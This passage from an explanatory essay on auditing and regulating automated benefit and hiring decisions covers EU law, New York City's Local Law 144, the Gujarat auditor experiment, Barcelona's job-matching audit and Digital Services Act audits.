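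In February 2025 the Court went further on explanations. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data had been used and how, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Claimants facing a solely automated decision can already rely on this right, though national law may restrict it to protect fraud investigations.

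EU equality law also applies now, but unevenly. It forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in social protection, and by sex in much of statutory social security. The EU directive on age, disability and religion covers employment, so protection against a benefits score that disadvantages disabled people depends largely on national law. EU law doesn't protect single parents as a group, although a score that singles them out may discriminate indirectly against women. As in France, the agency generally has to justify itself only after claimants produce facts that suggest discrimination. Finding those facts is difficult, and two directives from 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to strengthen the investigative powers of their equality bodies.

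Together, the old and new laws cover most of the seven requirements in the 2019 EU guidelines. The middle column shows who has to check a benefits score before it goes into use.

| Requirement | Main legal duties | Who must check beforehand | Who can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Staff can override the system (Art. 14); the agency gives trained people that task (Art. 26) | Provider and agency | Market surveillance authority |
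| Reliability | Suitable levels of accuracy, which the provider states (Art. 15) | Provider | Market surveillance authority |
| Privacy and data | Sound training data (Art. 10); accurate personal data (GDPR) | Provider and agency | Data protection authority, market surveillance authority, courts |
| Transparency | Instructions, notice to claimants, registration, explanations (Arts. 13, 26, 49, 86) | Provider and agency | Market surveillance authority; anyone can read the database |
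| Fair treatment | Bias checks (Art. 10); rights assessment (Art. 27); equality law | Provider and agency | Equality bodies, courts, market surveillance authority |
| Society and environment | Voluntary codes only (Art. 95) | Nobody | Nobody |
| Accountability | Logs, quality management (Arts. 12, 17) | Provider | Market surveillance authority |

### Too heavy or too weak

Critics who think the Act asks too much are mostly concerned about its effect on companies. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, has called for the high-risk rules to be suspended. Draghi also says the GDPR has raised data costs for European businesses by 20 per cent relative to American ones. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia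 Raposo complains of overregulation and unfinished standards. She doubts that any standard can work across sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, and thinks the amendment only gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain".

The argument about competitiveness has little force for benefits, since agencies don't lose claimants to competitors abroad. Raposo argues more convincingly that complicated and uncertain rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, time and money. She is thinking of large companies and start-ups, but the point is just as true of a ministry and a claimant. If nobody can say what Article 10 requires of a benefits score, the uncertainty will be much harder for Ana to cope with than for her agency.

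Nine organisations, including Amnesty International, make the opposite complaint in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They object that lawmakers reopened the Act before its main safeguards had applied, without a proper impact assessment, while public services were already using the systems those safeguards are for. They wanted guidance, money and enforcement instead of a delay. They also criticise the thinner register entries, which will make it harder for outsiders to see whether providers are using the exemption honestly. Finally, they worry that the new permission to test for bias will make it normal to feed sensitive data into AI systems. That worry is fair, but without such data an agency may be unable to discover that it is discriminating.

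Both sides are partly right about benefits systems. These systems will generate a great deal of paperwork that no outsider has to examine before they go live. Cutting the paperwork would save agencies some money but leave inspectors with less evidence. Requiring an outside assessment would put the paperwork to better use. The Commission could use Article 43(6) to require one, starting with benefits systems, but Raposo notes that suitably qualified notified bodies are already scarce. It is also not obvious that compulsory audits, which New York City has required for some hiring software since 2023, would find much.

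## Do required outside audits work?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer may not use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. A rejected applicant is in a different position from Ana, but the law includes much of what critics of guidelines ask for: a statutory requirement, an outside auditor, publication and fines.

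### What New York makes employers measure

The audit centres on the impact ratio. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, define it as a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the rules' example, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, a selection rate of 40 per cent. If white men had the highest rate, at 55 per cent, the ratio for Hispanic women would be 40 ÷ 55, or 0.73. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

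Under the American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further review, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the people selected were qualified, so it tests only for statistical parity, the simplest of the measures Amsterdam could have used for Smart Check.

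When a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large differences in who is later selected. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, women have a 6 per cent chance of an interview and men 14 per cent, a ratio of 0.43. Ana's agency investigates people whose scores are in the top 2 per cent, so a comparison at the median would show very little about whom it investigates.

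An audit may also pool data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The figures below are invented.

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.25 |
| Technical work | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
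| Both together | 65 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.93 |

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. This could happen if an audit pools results across roles. For example, women applying for technical work could have half the chance men have, while the pooled result looks fine.

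### Silence without a provable breach

An employer has to commission an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the score a weight of 45 per cent and the interview 40 per cent therefore falls under the law, while another using the same software with those weights swapped does not. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and applicants can't see the weights.

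In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers comply. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

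The study found no posted audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but this doesn't show how many broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have kept a bad result quiet. Only some of these are breaches. The 18 posted audits would mean 45 per cent compliance if 40 of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, but 9 per cent if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer. Galdón-Clavell, an auditor whose work in Barcelona is discussed below, cites the result as 5 per cent of "covered employers", although according to the study nobody can calculate the rate for that group.

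Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider can confirm that one employer has complied but can't establish that another has not. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been honest, but an evasive employer would have given the same answer.

The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city published ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took the report down without explaining why.

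Employers have an understandable motive for withholding a bad report. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help applicants sue, or attract the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Wright and colleagues think a federal case could cost much more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Their example, a case about software that rejected older applicants, is a little weak because it settled for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines. But the city's fine was unlikely in practice, because enforcement depended on complaints and Wright and colleagues knew of none.

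One solution would be a safe harbour, a promise that nobody can use a published audit against the employer. That would probably produce more reports but would also remove the main consequence of an unfavourable one. Cnaf faced a similar problem in France when claimants used its study of over-represented groups against it in court.

The federal threat has also weakened. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Burrows chaired the EEOC, so she is defending her former agency's work. If she is right about the direction of policy, employers have less reason to hide a low ratio or do anything about it.

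The law may have had some effect on how employers hire. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still uses them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants there is unknown, because the law doesn't require employers to report how fairly their human recruiters choose.

Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by a system's purpose. Any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, and every audit report would go into one public collection. Ana's agency could then not avoid an audit by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision. The EU AI Act partly follows this approach, since it lists high-risk systems by purpose and requires providers that claim an exemption to register.

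### An enforcer that found one problem

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

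The department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody had established that all 17 were breaches, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which suggests that it had access to the instructions and expertise it needed to do better.

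The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm expects more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. These changes could fix the hotline and the superficial reviews, but employers would keep the discretion over scope that the city wrote into its rules.

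New York has also been slow to act on audits of its own systems. In August 2026 the Comptroller reported that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*). This is closer to Ana's case than hiring is. Even with an independent auditor that published its findings and followed up, the city had not finished the work after three years.

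### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that outside audits can change conduct comes from a field experiment on factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Supporters of third-party oversight cite it when they propose paying auditors from a common pool.

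Gujarat already required annual audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor measured each plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution control board. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing arrangement. For the others, the researchers and the board changed several things at once:

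- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

Among the plants that kept the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

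Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they also reported more truthfully under the new one. Auditors therefore responded to who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone would check their work, so the old system's failure cannot be blamed only on dishonest or incompetent people.

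The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old arrangement. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the old 42nd percentile. This average improvement is modest, and it came mostly from the heaviest polluters. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the board concentrated its harshest penalties on extreme violations and could order a plant to close.

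In the control group, an outside firm carried out a compulsory audit of each plant every year, yet these audits mostly gave the regulator false reassurance. This is auditor capture, in which an auditor comes to serve the organisation it is supposed to check. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. A government that copied the central fund but left out the back-checks couldn't tell from this experiment whether its reform would work.

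### From smoke to benefit claims

A back-check works when a second person can measure the same thing and should get nearly the same answer. Parts of a benefits system meet that condition. For example, two auditors who looked at Ana's brother's lease should agree on whether he lived with her in June.

Suppose an auditor examines 50 of an agency's repayment demands and dishonestly clears 10 that rested on old register entries. If a second auditor rechecks 10 of the 50 files at random, the chance of catching at least one false clearance is about 92 per cent. If the first auditor had falsified only one file, the chance of catching it would be 20 per cent.

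Fairness is harder to back-check. Gujarat's auditors compared a reading with a legal limit, but the law sets no limit on the gap between single parents and other claimants. Until a legislature sets one, a back-check can't show that the first auditor was wrong.

Benefits agencies also differ from factories in ways that could weaken the effect. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a market of auditors, so random assignment could keep an auditor from depending on any one plant for work. In a country with one national benefits agency, every audit firm may hope to please that single client, so random assignment would probably help less. Officials may also have less to lose than plant owners, who lose money when the board closes a plant. If a government's fraud score is stopped, the officials who run it may face little more than embarrassment.

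However, wrongful demands may be easier to prevent than emissions. An agency can often stop one by making a phone call before sending it, while a factory may have to buy equipment to cut its emissions.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

In Barcelona, the auditors had much better data than New York's law demands. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that matches job seekers with employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, describes an audit of about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. It followed candidates through seven stages:

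1. an employer submits a vacancy
2. the agency assigns it to an analyst
3. the analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters
4. the analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue
5. the platform returns a list of profiles
6. the analyst picks a shortlist
7. the employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice

Over the whole process, women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The auditors found a different pattern in the shortlists when they separated the types of job.

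| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The overall figure did not show how results differed by job type and sector. Women did as well as men in the worst-paid and part-time jobs but worse in the others. Within 15 of 20 sectors, the platform and analysts also matched women to vacancies with lower salaries.

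Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. This is a little unfair, because New York's rules cover screening as well as hiring, so an auditor would have calculated a ratio for both the shortlist and the final choice. But the rules would not have required a separate ratio for mid-salary jobs.

The audit can't explain the disparities because the data don't include candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. Suppose half of the men matched to mid-salary jobs had the experience employers wanted, but only 39 per cent of the women did. If analysts shortlisted qualified men and women at the same rate, the ratio would be 0.78, almost exactly what the audit found. There might still be a problem with what employers asked for, but it would be different from bias in the software or among the analysts.

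Other gaps make the exact numbers less certain. The candidate's sex was missing from 24 per cent of records. Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.9 per cent, was higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands evidently omit many entries. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. They might have been excluded from the service or removed when the data was prepared.

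TalentClue's vendor did not tell Barcelona Activa or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people, or whether it had ever tested the platform for fairness. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so or which profiles a search left out. The auditors therefore couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates. The city had bought a system it could not explain to its auditors, and only a contract term or a law could have forced the vendor to disclose how it worked.

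The gap between men and women on the shortlists narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also fell, from roughly 18 to 9 per cent, but the gap shrank faster, from about a third of the overall rate to about a seventh. An audit in either year alone would have been misleading about the other. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring, supported by outside evaluators, as well as periodic audits.

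She works for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems and would benefit if agencies followed that advice. But EU research funding supported the audit, so the firm wasn't relying on Barcelona Activa for its fee. The commercial interest is more reason to question the recommendation than to question the measurements. Monitoring is still sensible, but a benefits agency could do much of it with its own staff and have an outsider check the results. The audit shows what an outsider can find. It isn't evidence of what an audit can change, because it reports no change that Barcelona Activa made in response, and the gap narrowed before the audit was published.

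### Platforms that choose their auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether a platform meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society. The platform must publish the audit report. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain what it will do instead.

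This avoids New York's worst problem, because the European Commission, not the company, decides which platforms the law covers. The Commission can also fine platforms up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. But each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest by barring fees that depend on the result, auditors that have recently sold the platform related services, and auditors that have served for more than ten consecutive years. These rules remove the most obvious incentives, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the Act contains no routine back-checks.

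New York's rules have the same weakness, because the employer or vendor can hire any auditor with no financial stake in either of them. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. The law calls the auditor independent, but under the stricter definition in this field, these are second-party audits.

Weak audits allow audit washing, in which an organisation uses an audit to make a system look sound when the audit was too narrow or too friendly to show that. A company can do this without lying, for example by posting a pooled ratio of 0.93 on its careers page and letting applicants for technical jobs assume that it describes them.

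### When an audit changes what people do

These cases are very different, but they can be compared on a few points that an audit law has to settle.

| Scheme | Who decides whether an audit is due | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who rechecks the work | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | The employer, in practice | Employer or vendor | The city, superficially in the first two years | One employer said it had stopped using such tools there |
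| Gujarat, old system | The state | The plant | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Plants polluted more than under the new system |
| Gujarat, new system | The state | Random draw; central fund | Independent technical staff | Pollution fell |
| Barcelona | Nobody; the agency cooperated voluntarily | A research project with EU funding | No recheck described | None reported |
| Digital Services Act | The Commission, by number of users | The platform | The Commission, if it investigates | Hard to isolate, since every platform in scope must have an audit |

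Only Gujarat's new system offers good evidence that audits changed conduct. Under that system, the state decided which plants needed an audit, the auditors did not depend on the plants for work, somebody repeated their measurements, and a regulator could punish a plant that broke a clear limit. New York did not decide who needed an audit and never set a limit. Under Gujarat's old system, the state also decided which plants needed an audit, and there was a clear limit and a regulator, but the regulator was acting on false reports.

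An audit can work without meeting all four conditions. PwC's report on the Dutch student grants led to repayments even though the agency itself had hired PwC, because journalists had already made the issue public. Publicity can sometimes substitute for independence or a regulator's penalty. But it can't be relied on for a system nobody has heard of, and a routine audit is most valuable before a scandal.

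Published work on AI auditing is still far from Gujarat's design. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond a single model to how a system's parts, users and surroundings fit together. Ana's case needs this kind of audit because her trouble began in the link between the register and the score. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

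About two-thirds of the documents proposed a method rather than applying an existing one, so the review describes what researchers have proposed more than what agencies and companies do. It also covers literature found in late 2024. Still, it is telling that so many designs lacked independence even on paper, where it would have been easy to include. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where certification requires outside auditors, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system. They suggest that developers and managers often do the auditing partly because they are the ones who can see the data and the model.

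A law for benefits systems could address both access and independence by giving a court of audit the right to enter agencies, the power to choose the auditor at random, and a budget to pay for the audit. The law would also need to set consequences for the findings, because otherwise Ana's agency could publish an accurate report and keep sending the letters.
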